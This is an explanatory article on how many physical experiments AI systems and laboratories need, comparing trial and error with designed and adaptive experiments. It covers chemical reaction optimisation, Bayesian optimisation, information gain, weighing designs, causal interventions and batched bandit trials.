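# Trial and error versus designed experiments as ways for AI to learn about the physical world

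## What counts as trial and error, and what counts as a designed experiment

To learn how some part of the physical world works, a person or machine has to act on it or measure it and record what happens. Each action or measurement is an experiment, and experimenters differ in how they choose the next one. In trial and error, they try things and keep what works, with little or no model of what each attempt would reveal. In a designed experiment, they choose the action for what its outcome will reveal. Most laboratories, robots and AI systems work somewhere between these extremes.

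The difference matters for forecasts about AI, because faster thinking does not make a chemical react or a cell divide any sooner. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, pictured AI models that act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed but still have to wait for the physical world to respond. He added that many experiments must be done one after another, since each builds on the last. This waiting is a bottleneck, a step that limits the overall pace however fast the other steps are. If a project takes one week of thought and nine weeks of waiting for experiments, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish only a tenth sooner. To save more time, it would have to need fewer experiments, find quicker ones, or run more at once.

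Opinion is divided on how much slow physical tests limit the pace of discovery. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that they set a minimum time for discovery, however intelligent the system. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, expects access to the physical world to become a scarce resource once reasoning is abundant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Luuk cites as an opponent, holds that a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from little evidence. Amodei rejects both instant transformation and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that physical experiments would slow progress, but still rates a century of technological progress within a decade as more likely than not.

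### From blind search to adaptive design

A routine problem in chemistry illustrates the whole range from trial and error to designed experiments. The chemist wants a high yield, meaning that as much of the starting material as possible becomes the desired product, and can adjust the temperature, the reaction time and the ratio of one ingredient to another. Taylor, Pomberger and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization*, describe a case from their own laboratory in which pyrrolidine reacts with a second compound while both flow through a reactor. They allowed temperatures from 30 to 70 °C, reaction times from 0.5 to 3.5 minutes, and 2 to 10 molecules of pyrrolidine for each molecule of the other compound. Ten settings for each of the three variables would give a thousand possible experiments.

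Blind search means picking the settings at random, running the reaction, and keeping the best result so far. It wastes a lot of runs, but it assumes nothing about the chemistry. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that random sampling also converges predictably and doesn't require the experimenter to decide in advance how many runs to make. This is partly why researchers so often use it as a baseline for other methods.

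Chemists more commonly change one factor at a time. They hold everything else constant, find the best reaction time, fix it, and then look for the best temperature. This is orderly, but it belongs near the trial-and-error end because the chemist has no model of how the factors act together. Suppose that heat speeds up a reaction and also slowly destroys its product. A chemist who starts with long runs will find that a low temperature works best, and at that temperature long runs will look best, so the chemist never tries a short, hot run, which would have worked better. Taylor and colleagues add that someone who stops there has no good way of estimating how far away the true optimum is.

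Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Yewale, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry*, applied it to a different reaction with the same three adjustable settings (time, temperature and the ratio of ingredients). The reward rose with the concentration of product, with a bonus of 100 above one threshold and a penalty of 15 at or below a lower one. Early in training, random noise in its choices made the system try unfamiliar settings, and later it relied more on settings that had earned high rewards. It learned which settings earn reward without considering what each trial would reveal, so it is still on the trial-and-error half of the scale.

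Training ran for up to 100 episodes of ten steps each, or 1,000 trials. To keep costs down, the team ran these on a mathematical model of the reactor that it had fitted to real measurements. Yewale and colleagues report that their system needed about 50 per cent fewer experiments than one established search routine and about 75 per cent fewer than another. How impressive that is depends on whether one also counts the simulated trials, which used computing time but no chemicals, and the laboratory work needed to build the simulator.

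In a fixed design, the experimenter plans every experiment before seeing the first result. The simplest fixed design is an even grid. Another, the Latin hypercube, spreads its points evenly along the range of every factor but places them partly at random. For the pyrrolidine reaction, Taylor and colleagues used a smaller layout of 17 runs. If the three factors are pictured as the dimensions of a box, eight runs are at the corners, six at the centres of the faces and three in the middle. The middle runs repeat the same conditions to reveal any unnoticed drift, such as a stock solution going off.

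The chemist then fits a statistical model, a formula that predicts the yield at settings nobody has tried. For two factors *x*₁ and *x*₂ it typically looks like this:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + *b*₁₁*x*₁² + *b*₂₂*x*₂²

Here *y* is the yield and the *b*s are coefficients fitted to the data. The *x*₁*x*₂ term captures how the effect of temperature may depend on the reaction time, which varying one factor at a time misses. With three factors the formula has ten coefficients, and 17 runs are more than enough to estimate them. The model predicted higher yields from hotter, longer runs with more pyrrolidine, and the yield reached 93 per cent. The same conditions also produced the most impurity, so a chemist who cared about purity might have chosen differently. Such designs save more runs as the number of factors grows. For five factors, Taylor and colleagues put a complete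 three-level grid at 246 experiments and the economical version at 29, with little loss of accuracy.

A fixed design cannot respond to results, so even if the first few runs show that cool, short reactions hardly work, the schedule still includes the rest of them. In an adaptive design, the experimenter uses earlier results to choose each experiment or batch. Bayesian optimisation is the adaptive method that chemists have taken up most eagerly. It begins with a handful of runs, often chosen at random or from a small fixed design. A program then fits a statistical model that predicts the yield for every untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar yields, so its predictions are more certain close to past runs than far from them. A scoring rule ranks the untried combinations, favouring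 those with a high predicted yield but also those with a large uncertainty, because a poorly known region may contain better settings. The chemist runs the top-ranked combination, adds the result to the data, and repeats the process.

*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a harder problem with seven factors, including the choice of solvent and of two reagents. Bayesian optimisation found three sets of conditions with a 99 per cent yield in 40 experiments. These were run in four rounds, and the results of each round were used to choose the experiments in the next. Even this method is not at the far end of the scale, because it chooses experiments partly for the information they may provide and partly for their expected yield.

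How quickly any of these methods makes early progress depends on the prior, meaning what the learner believes before the first experiment. Senthil Vel, Llobet and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer learning for reaction optimisation*, review a series of experiments on sugars in which a search with no earlier data found its best conditions at the 63rd experiment. Two searches on closely related reactions, with the earlier data already in the model, took 18 and 23 experiments. The comparison is rough because the reactions were not identical, and the earlier data had itself taken 71 experiments to collect. A prior can also mislead. In another study from the same review, data from one reaction steered the early experiments on a slower, related reaction towards poor conditions, and a search without that data did better at first.

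A large language model has its own prior, learned from text. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) reports that, on simulated reactions, a method relying on a language model started strongly but stalled well below the best yield, while one that added a Gaussian process to refine the early guesses did not stall.

Industrial chemists mix these approaches. *Bayesian Optimization of a Suzuki Coupling for the Industrial Synthesis* describes a campaign to improve the production of an ingredient for the sartan family of drugs. The campaign involved at least six variables, and it began with a fixed design and continued with Bayesian optimisation. Productivity rose as much as fourfold and cost fell by around 30 per cent, with fewer experiments than a complete fixed design would have taken.

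In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks the experiments and machines carry them out. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the cycle: represent what is known, select an experiment, translate it into instructions for the equipment, run it, analyse the data, update the model and repeat. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers compare it with a reference method and calculate an acceleration factor. If random sampling takes 60 experiments to reach a 90 per cent yield and the algorithm takes ten, the factor is six. The factor depends as much on the reference method as on the algorithm, and it counts only the number of experiments.

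### What an experiment costs

Experiments are easy to count, but a learner can run out of other resources first, such as time. Elapsed time depends more on the number of rounds than on the total number of runs. A chemist with 17 small reactors could finish the 17-run design in a single round, whereas an adaptive search that needed only ten runs, one after another, would take ten times as long.

Heating, pumping and measuring use energy, and so does choosing what to test. DeBardeleben points out that every model call and every simulation uses time and energy before any candidate reaches a laboratory. The cost of a run also varies greatly. Trying a new temperature costs almost nothing, while a new catalyst may have to be bought from a supplier or synthesized over weeks.

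Failed trials can also do damage. King observes that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put people at risk, whereas a false sentence from a language model is merely undesirable. Practising in simulation is appealing in large part because a failed trial there breaks nothing.

A method can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. In *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization*, Schoepfer, Weinreich and colleagues (2024) simulated searches through 1,728 recorded results for one palladium-catalysed reaction, choosing five experiments per round. They compared standard Bayesian optimisation with a version that lowers an experiment's score by the price of any chemical not yet in stock. The averages over 100 simulated searches were as follows.

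| Method | Experiments to pass 99% yield | Rounds | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 25 | 5 | $1,592 |
| Cost-informed version | 40 | 8 | $1,156 |

The cost-informed search needed 60 per cent more experiments and three more rounds, but cost 27 per cent less. The paper's figure of 38 per cent matches the same saving divided by the smaller total. The cost-informed search would therefore suit a laboratory on a tight budget better than one in a hurry. Both searches began with 144 recorded results for a cheap and poorly performing catalyst component, so a chemist with no data should not expect to finish in 25 experiments.

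### Finding what works and finding out why

Optimising a reaction is a different goal from explaining it, but success at the first can be mistaken for success at the second. The statistical model of the pyrrolidine reaction relates settings to yields without describing the chemistry that connects them. It is reliable only between 30 and 70 °C, the range tested. The best yields were towards the hot end of that range, so a chemist would want to know the yield at 80 °C, which the model cannot reliably predict. A mechanistic model describes the individual steps of the reaction and the speed of each. Building one takes more expertise and a series of measurements over time, but the chemist can use it to predict what happens outside the tested range.

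Taylor and colleagues give an example from the manufacture of cediranib, a cancer drug. Impurities appeared when chemists scaled up a step that joins two compounds. If the compounds reacted directly, the rate should have depended on the concentrations of both, but the measurements did not fit that pattern. This suggested that a slower step came first, and further experiments confirmed that one compound was gradually turning into a reactive intermediate, which then combined quickly with the other. Knowing this, the chemists raised the yield by choosing a better solvent and adjusting the amount of base. A search for yield alone might have found the same settings, but it would not have revealed the intermediate.

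The choice of goal also changes which experiment is worth running. An experimenter who wants an explanation can rank experiments by expected information gain, which is how much the outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty on average. The gain is measured in bits, and an outcome that settles which of two equally likely explanations is correct provides one bit. Walker and Ravisankar (2019), in *Bayesian Design of Experiments*, calculate this quantity before any laboratory work begins. In one example, temperature is the adjustable setting, as in the search for yield, but they look for the temperature that would teach them most about their model of the reaction. The yield at that temperature could easily be poor.

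Two early robots illustrate the two goals. Adam, which studied yeast genes, represented competing hypotheses in logical form and selected experiments to discriminate between them. Its successor, Eve, worked on early-stage drug discovery and focused on searching through compounds efficiently. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, which can optimise well without forming an explicit hypothesis. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise argues that AI has succeeded in science mainly on problems that people have already stated well and that call for optimisation within set limits. If an AI needs fewer experiments to solve problems of that kind, this is weak evidence about how many it would need to work out a mechanism that nobody yet understands.

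## How many experiments are needed in theory

For simple, idealised problems, mathematicians can calculate how many experiments each method takes. The number ranges from a handful to millions, depending on how good the method is, what the learner knows beforehand and how much each outcome reveals. These calculations count only experiments, and most assume the experiments are run one at a time.

### Random search and repeated halving

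Random search, at the trial-and-error end of the scale, is the easiest method to analyse. Take a chemist who would be satisfied with any recipe in the best 1 per cent and who picks recipes at random. Each pick has a 99 per cent chance of missing, so the chance that all *n* picks miss is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50 per cent at the 69th try. A chemist needs 299 tries to be 95 per cent sure of success, and 459 to be 99 per cent sure.

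The formula doesn't include the number of possible recipes or ingredients, so random search can look better than its reputation suggests. But the best 1 per cent of recipes may not be good enough. If a reaction works only when each of three settings is in the right tenth of its range, one recipe in a thousand works, and it takes 693 random tries to have a 50 per cent chance of finding one. With seven such settings, it takes almost seven million.

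A random searcher learns nothing from a miss about where to look next, but an experimenter who knows something about the structure of the problem can use each result to choose the next test, and so may need far fewer tests. Suppose a material is solid below some temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C and liquid above it, and an experimenter wants to find the melting point to within one degree. Testing at evenly spaced temperatures, fixed in advance, takes about 1,000 tests. The experimenter could instead test at 500 °C first. If the material is still solid, the melting point must be higher, so the next test is at 750 °C, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For a precision of one part in a million, even spacing takes about a million tests, while repeated halving takes 20.

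Researchers in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses its own data, have studied this contrast in general terms. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) includes scientific experiments among the queries such a learner can make. Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) explains that finding a threshold to within an error of ε takes a number of randomly chosen examples proportional to 1/ε, but a number of tests proportional to log(1/ε) if each test halves the remaining range. Making the answer ten times more precise therefore takes ten times as many random examples, but only three or four more halving tests.

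Each test in halving depends on the result of the one before, so its ten tests take ten rounds, while the evenly spaced tests could all run in one round. Unlike random search, halving also requires that there be a single threshold.

### Savings from a fixed design

An experimenter can also save measurements without using earlier results to choose later ones. A two-pan balance measures the difference between the weights on its left and right pans, with some random error. The variance of that error, written σ², is the average of the squared error. Weighing four objects separately takes four weighings and gives each weight with an error variance of σ².

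The statistician Harold Hotelling found a better way. Ogawa (1951), in *A Remark on the Efficiency of the Designs of Weighing Experiments*, credits him with first discussing the problem, in 1944. His method puts every object on the balance every time and changes only which pan each object goes in. For objects A, B, C and D, the schedule looks like this.

| Weighing | Left pan | Right pan | Reading, apart from error |
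|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | empty | A + B + C + D |
| 2 | A, B | C, D | A + B − C − D |
| 3 | A, C | B, D | A − B + C − D |
| 4 | A, D | B, C | A − B − C + D |

Adding the four readings cancels B, C and D and leaves four times the weight of A, so the experimenter divides the sum by four to find A. The four errors are independent, so their sum has a variance of 4σ². Dividing the sum by four divides its variance by 16, which leaves σ²/4. To find B, the experimenter adds the first two readings, subtracts the last two and divides by four. C and D work the same way. Four combined weighings therefore give every weight with a quarter of the error variance of a single weighing, or half the typical error. Weighing the objects separately would take 16 measurements to match that.

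The saving grows with the number of objects. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, gives an example with eight objects where eight combined weighings are as precise as 64 separate ones. Raghavarao, in *Some Optimum Weighing Designs*, reports that Hotelling proved σ²/*N* is the lowest possible variance for *N* objects in *N* weighings. Except when *N* is two, an arrangement can reach that limit only if *N* is a multiple of four.

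The combined design is better because every reading contributes to the estimate of every weight. The corner runs in the 17-run design for the pyrrolidine reaction have the same advantage, because each run provides information about all three factors: temperature, time and the ratio of ingredients. Changing one factor at a time is more like weighing the objects separately.

In Pronzato's formula, the precision of the estimates depends on which pan each object is in, not on what the objects weigh. Looking at the early readings therefore would not help the experimenter improve the rest of the schedule. But in finding a melting point, the most useful next test depends on the melting point itself, so the experimenter gains by adapting to earlier results.

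The gain also depends on the instrument. Pronzato notes that the balance must be able to hold all the objects at once, and that the advantage shrinks if its errors grow with the load. A spring balance has only one pan, so the experimenter can add objects but cannot weigh them against each other. *On Hotelling's Weighing Problem* (Mood, 1946) found that the variance is then about 4σ²/*N*, which would leave little or no benefit for four objects. Physicists use the same method in spectroscopy and imaging, where a mask lets a single detector record many quantities in different combinations. *Sharp images from diffuse beams* (2019) explains that the full gain is possible only if measuring several quantities together adds no more error than measuring one.

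### Measuring what an experiment can teach

Halving and combined weighing each suit a particular kind of problem. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure that applies to any experiment whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world. It became what statisticians now call expected information gain. It starts from the learner's uncertainty, or entropy:

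*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the learner gives to explanation *i*. With eight equally likely explanations, *H* is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight. The expected information gain compares this uncertainty before and after the experiment:

expected information gain = *H*(before) − average *H*(after)

An experiment's expected information gain is an average over its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that this average equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the outcome, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The gain is zero if each outcome has the same probability under every explanation.

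Suppose four of the eight explanations predict a positive result and the other four predict a negative one. Either result rules out four explanations and reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the test provides 1 bit of information.

Now take a test for which only one explanation predicts a positive result. There is a one-in-eight chance of a positive, which would settle the question and gain all 3 bits. Far more often the result is negative and seven explanations survive. Their uncertainty is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, so the gain is only 0.19 bit. On average the test gains

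(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19) ≈ 0.54 bit

Splitting the remaining explanations evenly with each test takes fewer tests on average than checking them one by one, although a one-by-one check can end the search immediately. With eight explanations, even splits find the right one in three tests, while one-by-one checking takes 4.4 on average and seven at worst. With 1,024, even splits take ten tests and one-by-one checking takes about 512 on average.

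A yes-or-no outcome provides at most 1 bit, so identifying one of 1,024 equally likely explanations takes at least ten such experiments on average, however intelligent the learner is. Fewer experiments may be enough with an instrument that has eight clearly distinguishable readings, which can provide up to 3 bits at a time. Prior knowledge can also reduce the number needed. If it justifies 90 per cent confidence in one of eight explanations, and the other seven are equally likely, the starting uncertainty is only about 0.75 bit.

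In an adaptive version, the experimenter runs the experiment with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities and calculates again. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) judge that this is usually more effective than choosing every experiment in advance. Expected gain is widely used, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). Pronzato describes a similar but simpler rule for choosing between two rival formulas, in which the experimenter fits both to the data so far, then runs the next experiment where their predictions differ most.

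Calculating how informative an experiment is likely to be can take a lot of computing. For each possible outcome, a program has to average over all the explanations that could have produced it, and then average again over the outcomes. Rainforth and colleagues show that when this is done in the standard way, by random sampling, the mean squared error of the estimate falls at best in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power −2/3. Cutting that error a hundredfold therefore takes at least a thousand times as much computing. Newer methods need less, and even the standard method may be worthwhile for a learner with plenty of computing power and few chances to experiment.

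### When reward comes only at the end

Some problems are far harder for trial and error than any search for a good recipe. In the "combination lock", a standard example in reinforcement learning, a learner faces a series of choices, each with one right and one wrong option. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the learner receives a reward only for completing the whole series. With 20 choices, a random attempt has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the first success takes about a million attempts on average.

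*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this example to show how badly undirected exploration can fail. The number of attempts needed doubles with every choice added to the chain. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why this happens in Q-learning, a common method that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero, and the system keeps choosing at random until it happens to perform the whole rewarded sequence. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) traces the general theorem to work by Whitehead in 1991.

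If the learner can see and remember where each attempt ended, every failure settles one more choice. For example, an attempt that ends at the third choice shows that the first two choices were right and that the other option is right at the third. The learner therefore succeeds by the 21st attempt at the latest. About half of its first guesses will be right, so it needs 11 attempts on average.

The improvement depends on what the learner observes as well as how it reasons. If the learner could see only whether the whole chain had succeeded, each failure would rule out just one of about a million sequences. Even a perfect planner who never repeated a sequence would need about half a million attempts on average, because a first attempt would provide only about 0.00002 bit of information. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* makes the related point that, in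 reinforcement learning in general, a learner can work out which actions deserve credit because it observes the intermediate states and rewards. A chemist developing a 20-step synthesis might therefore gain more from testing the product after each step than from choosing recipes more cleverly.

Some methods fall between random attempts and careful elimination, exploring deliberately without working out everything an attempt would reveal. One approach adds a bonus to the estimated value of options the learner has little data on. The bonus leads the learner to try unfamiliar parts of the chain before it has earned any reward, so the number of attempts needed grows as a power of the chain's length instead of doubling with each added choice.

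Trial and error can also do well if rewards come often enough. If a wrong choice at the lock no longer ends the attempt and the reward is the number of right choices, the learner can start with any sequence, switch one choice at a time and keep each change that raises the reward. It needs at most 21 attempts and no model of the lock. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies several properties of a problem that limit how many samples random exploration needs. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), on the other hand, treats the chain as representative of problems with rare rewards and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known among researchers for being very hard to explore. Whether a physical task needs anywhere near a million attempts depends largely on what the learner can measure along the way.

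### Noise, complicated hypotheses and wrong models

Design saves the most tests when results are clean and answers are simple, but it still saves many when noise is moderate. If one reading in ten is wrong in the search for the melting point, taking the majority of seven readings at each temperature reduces the chance of a wrong step to about 0.3 per cent. The search then takes 70 tests instead of ten, still far fewer than 1,000, and ends in the right place about 97 per cent of the time. The expected information gain from an even split is 1 bit if the reading is always right, 0.53 bit if it is wrong one time in ten, and only 0.03 bit if it is wrong four times in ten. At that last error rate, the experimenter needs at least 34 times as many tests as with perfect readings.

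Noise is most harmful when it is concentrated near the boundary that the experimenter is trying to find. Close to a threshold, an outcome may be almost a coin toss, and repeatedly halving the search range leads the experimenter to test there. For such cases, Zhu describes a lower bound of order 1/ε² on the number of experiments, which Kääriäinen proved in 2006. To tell an outcome that occurs 51 per cent of the time from one that occurs 49 per cent of the time, ε is 0.01 and the experimenter needs about 10,000 repeats. After *n* repeats, the observed frequency has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*, so 10,000 repeats reduce it to half a percentage point. Choosing experiments more cleverly cannot reduce this number, because the experimenter can only repeat the same one.

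Zhu gets round this by letting the learner abstain, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for a random guess. The learner no longer has to run thousands of tests on cases that are too close to call, so it again needs exponentially fewer tests, without any assumption that noise is low. This is useful if someone can leave a few cases undecided or pass them to an expert, but not if they need to know which side of the line those cases fall on.

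A larger range of possible answers can remove the advantage even without noise. Halving works because each result rules out half of the remaining possible thresholds. Suppose instead that a material has a useful property only within a window one degree wide, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 °C. A negative result at 500 °C rules out almost nothing, and the first test is expected to provide only about 0.01 bit of information. The experimenter will need about 500 tests on average, and up to 1,000.

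Zhu writes that exponential gains from choosing examples typically appear only for relatively simple families of hypotheses and under favourable noise conditions. Hanneke reports a 2005 result by Dasgupta that for many problems, including some simple and natural ones, a learner that chooses its examples does no better in the worst case than one that receives them at random.

Hanneke's own theorem is more encouraging. It shows that, for noise-free problems in a broad class, any method that learns from random examples can be turned into one that chooses its examples and eventually needs fewer of them. This is compatible with results like Dasgupta's because those apply to learners that must also establish that their answer is good, whereas Hanneke counts only the examples needed to find a good answer. In the window problem, an experimenter who happens to hit the window can quickly find its edges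 by repeated halving, but would have to search the whole range to prove that there is no second window. Hanneke's guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it holds once the required accuracy is high enough, so a laboratory limited to 40 runs may not benefit.

Both sets of results assume that the right answer is among those the learner is considering. For example, a substance might react between 300 and 400 °C, stop reacting, and start again above 700 °C. An experimenter who assumes a single threshold, and sees no reaction at 500 °C but a reaction at 750 °C, would use the other eight tests to close in on 700 °C. All ten results would fit the assumption, and the experimenter would miss the lower band. A crude schedule with a test every 50 degrees would have found it. The efficient design saves tests by skipping temperatures where the model already predicts the result, which makes it less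 likely to reveal that the model is wrong.

Updating the probabilities does not solve this problem, because it only moves probability among the explanations already in the set. If all eight are wrong, one may still end up looking nearly certain. Rainforth and colleagues accept that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model matches reality, and they suggest that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

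Pronzato gives an example from medicine. A researcher takes eight blood samples over 12 hours to estimate four unknowns in a model of how a drug flows into the blood and moves between the blood and other tissues. A conventional schedule has eight different sampling times. The schedule that is optimal for precision has only four, at 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, with two samples taken at each. It gives much more precise estimates, but four distinct times are too few to test whether a model with four unknowns is valid. Pronzato also computed this schedule from the true values of the unknowns, which a real researcher would not have.

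One remedy is to consider more explanations when predictions fail. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that compares its best model with the data and, if the errors are too large, uses a large language model to generate new candidates. It then picks experiments on which the candidates disagree. The outcome therefore depends on the quality of the candidates. In one simulated enzyme reaction, the true rate keeps rising as a power of the concentration, but after 15 experiments the program had settled on a formula in which the rate levels off. Its prediction error was more than twice the pass mark, while a rival program that fitted a simple power law passed.

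### Why observation alone can leave causes unknown

Unlike the learners discussed so far, a learner that can only observe faces a limit that more data may not remove. Suppose the activity of two genes rises and falls together. The first gene may drive the second, or the second may drive the first, and either could produce the same correlation. Without further assumptions about the form of the relationship, more observations won't show which gene drives the other. But if a biologist sets the activity of the first gene at random and the second still varies with it, the first must influence the second.

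Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. If rain and a sprinkler independently wet a lawn, they are unrelated overall. They are related among wet lawns, however, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. This pattern identifies the wet lawn as the common effect. In the worst case, every variable is directly connected to every other, so no such pattern exists and observation alone cannot determine any of the directions.

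Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many interventions would then be enough. When an experimenter randomises a variable, its usual causes no longer affect it. The experiment therefore reveals what that variable influences and hides what influences it. For any pair of variables there are three possibilities:

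- If the experimenter randomises exactly one of them, the experiment tests for an influence in that direction.
- If the experimenter randomises neither, the experiment shows whether the two are directly connected, but may leave the direction open.
- If the experimenter randomises both, it reveals nothing about the connection between them.

Every pair of variables needs either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and a test for a connection. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs *N* − 1 experiments in the worst case for *N* variables (with *N* greater than 2), even if each experiment is chosen using the results of earlier ones. If the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, and *N* is a power of two, log₂ *N* + 1 experiments are always enough and in the worst case necessary. The worst case for eight variables is then four experiments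 instead of seven, and for 1,024 variables it is 11 instead of 1,023.

A fixed schedule achieves this. Eight variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises one variable and not the other. A final round of pure observation tests all the pairs for a connection. As with the balance, this takes fewer experiments because each one gives information about many things at once.

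Such large interventions may be impossible in practice. With 1,024 genes, the schedule would involve manipulating 512 at once, which a cell might not survive. A biologist who could manipulate at most 32 at a time would need 111 experiments, according to the formula Eberhardt and colleagues derive for restricted interventions. Each experiment is a whole randomised study, with enough measurements to establish reliably which variables are related. Eberhardt and colleagues stress that their bounds do not include the number of measurements needed.

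The bounds also assume that no unmeasured factor affects two or more of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that data selection introduces no bias. Prior knowledge about which causes are plausible can reduce the number of experiments needed. For systems with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that *N* experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ *N* on many at once (20 for 1,024 variables), would always be enough to determine the causal relations among the observable variables.

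Finding the hidden mechanism itself may take more than that, or be impossible. Murphy notes that observation alone typically cannot identify a model with hidden variables, and that interventions can separate explanations that observation cannot. But two different hidden mechanisms may predict similar results for the interventions an experimenter can perform. He therefore judges his program by how well it predicts the results of new experiments, and does not require it to recover a unique true mechanism.

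## The time, energy and money that experiments take

The method that needs the fewest experiments is not always the fastest or the cheapest.

### Fewer tests or fewer days

Suppose an experimenter is looking for a threshold among a million positions, and each test takes a day. Repeated halving, a fully adaptive method, takes 20 tests and so 20 days. If the experimenter can run nine tests at once, spacing them evenly divides the remaining range into ten parts instead of two. The range then shrinks tenfold each day, and the search takes six days. A fixed design, at the other extreme, tests every position at once, in one day.

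| Tests run at once | Days | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| about a million | 1 | about a million |

Running more tests at once and allowing more days both give diminishing returns. Running 99 tests at once makes the search less than seven times as fast as running one at a time. Allowing a second day cuts the number of tests about 500-fold, but going from six days to 20 saves only 34 tests.

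The cheapest schedule depends on how much a day's delay costs. If each test costs $100, halving is the cheapest schedule in the table when a day's delay costs less than about $240. Running nine tests at a time is cheapest when a day's delay costs between about $240 and $8,100, and running 99 at a time is cheapest between $8,100 and about $170,000.

All this assumes that a batch takes no longer than a single test. That is realistic if most of the day is spent waiting for a culture to grow, but not if one robot has to prepare the samples one after another. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) describes a robot that mixed dyes one sample at a time, taking about four minutes each. At that rate, 20 tests take 80 minutes and 54 take 216, so halving would be both the cheapest and the fastest method.

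### How few rounds of adaptation are enough

Most experiments give noisier results than a search for a clean threshold. Statisticians model the noisy case as a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards, such as two treatments for the same disease. Regret is the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. A learner that sees each result before making the next choice can keep its worst-case regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

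Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied how much worse a learner does when results arrive in only a few batches, as in clinical trials. Their method gives each treatment to half of the patients in the first batch and compares the results. If one treatment is clearly better, every later patient receives it. Otherwise, the method splits the next batch in half again. Before the last batch, it chooses whichever treatment has done better so far and gives it to all the remaining patients. The method is adaptive, but it aims more at reward than at information, so it falls about midway between trial and error and designed experiments.

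The table shows how the worst-case regret grows. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Batches | Regret grows as | With 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | 10,000 |
| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | *T*^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | *T*^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | *T*^(16/31) | 116 |
| No limit | *T*^(1/2) | 100 |

Batch sizes strongly affect how many patients get the worse treatment. In the three-batch version with 10,000 patients, the first comparison comes after roughly 200 patients and the second after roughly 2,700. A large difference between the treatments shows up in the first batch, before many patients have received the worse one. A small difference takes longer to detect, but each patient given the worse treatment then loses less by it. With five equal batches, half of the 2,000 patients in the first batch would get the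 worse treatment, however obvious the difference.

Perchet and colleagues give an example in which researchers have to wait six months to see whether a treatment has worked. Their method would take a year and a half, whereas an established method that uses as many as 56 batches would take 28 years. The established method generally had lower regret in their simulations, but in one set with 10,000 to 40,000 trials, their method had lower regret with five batches than the established method had with roughly 50.

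Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the theory to any number of options. The number of batches needed to come close to the best worst-case regret grows only as log log *T*, where *T* is the number of trials. Perchet and colleagues' formula gives about 3.8 batches for a million trials and 4.4 for a billion. Gao and colleagues also let the learner set the size of each batch after seeing earlier results, and proved that this hardly helps. An experimenter can therefore fix the batch sizes in advance and adapt only what goes into each batch. In their simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, a learner limited to four batches performed nearly as well as one with no limit.

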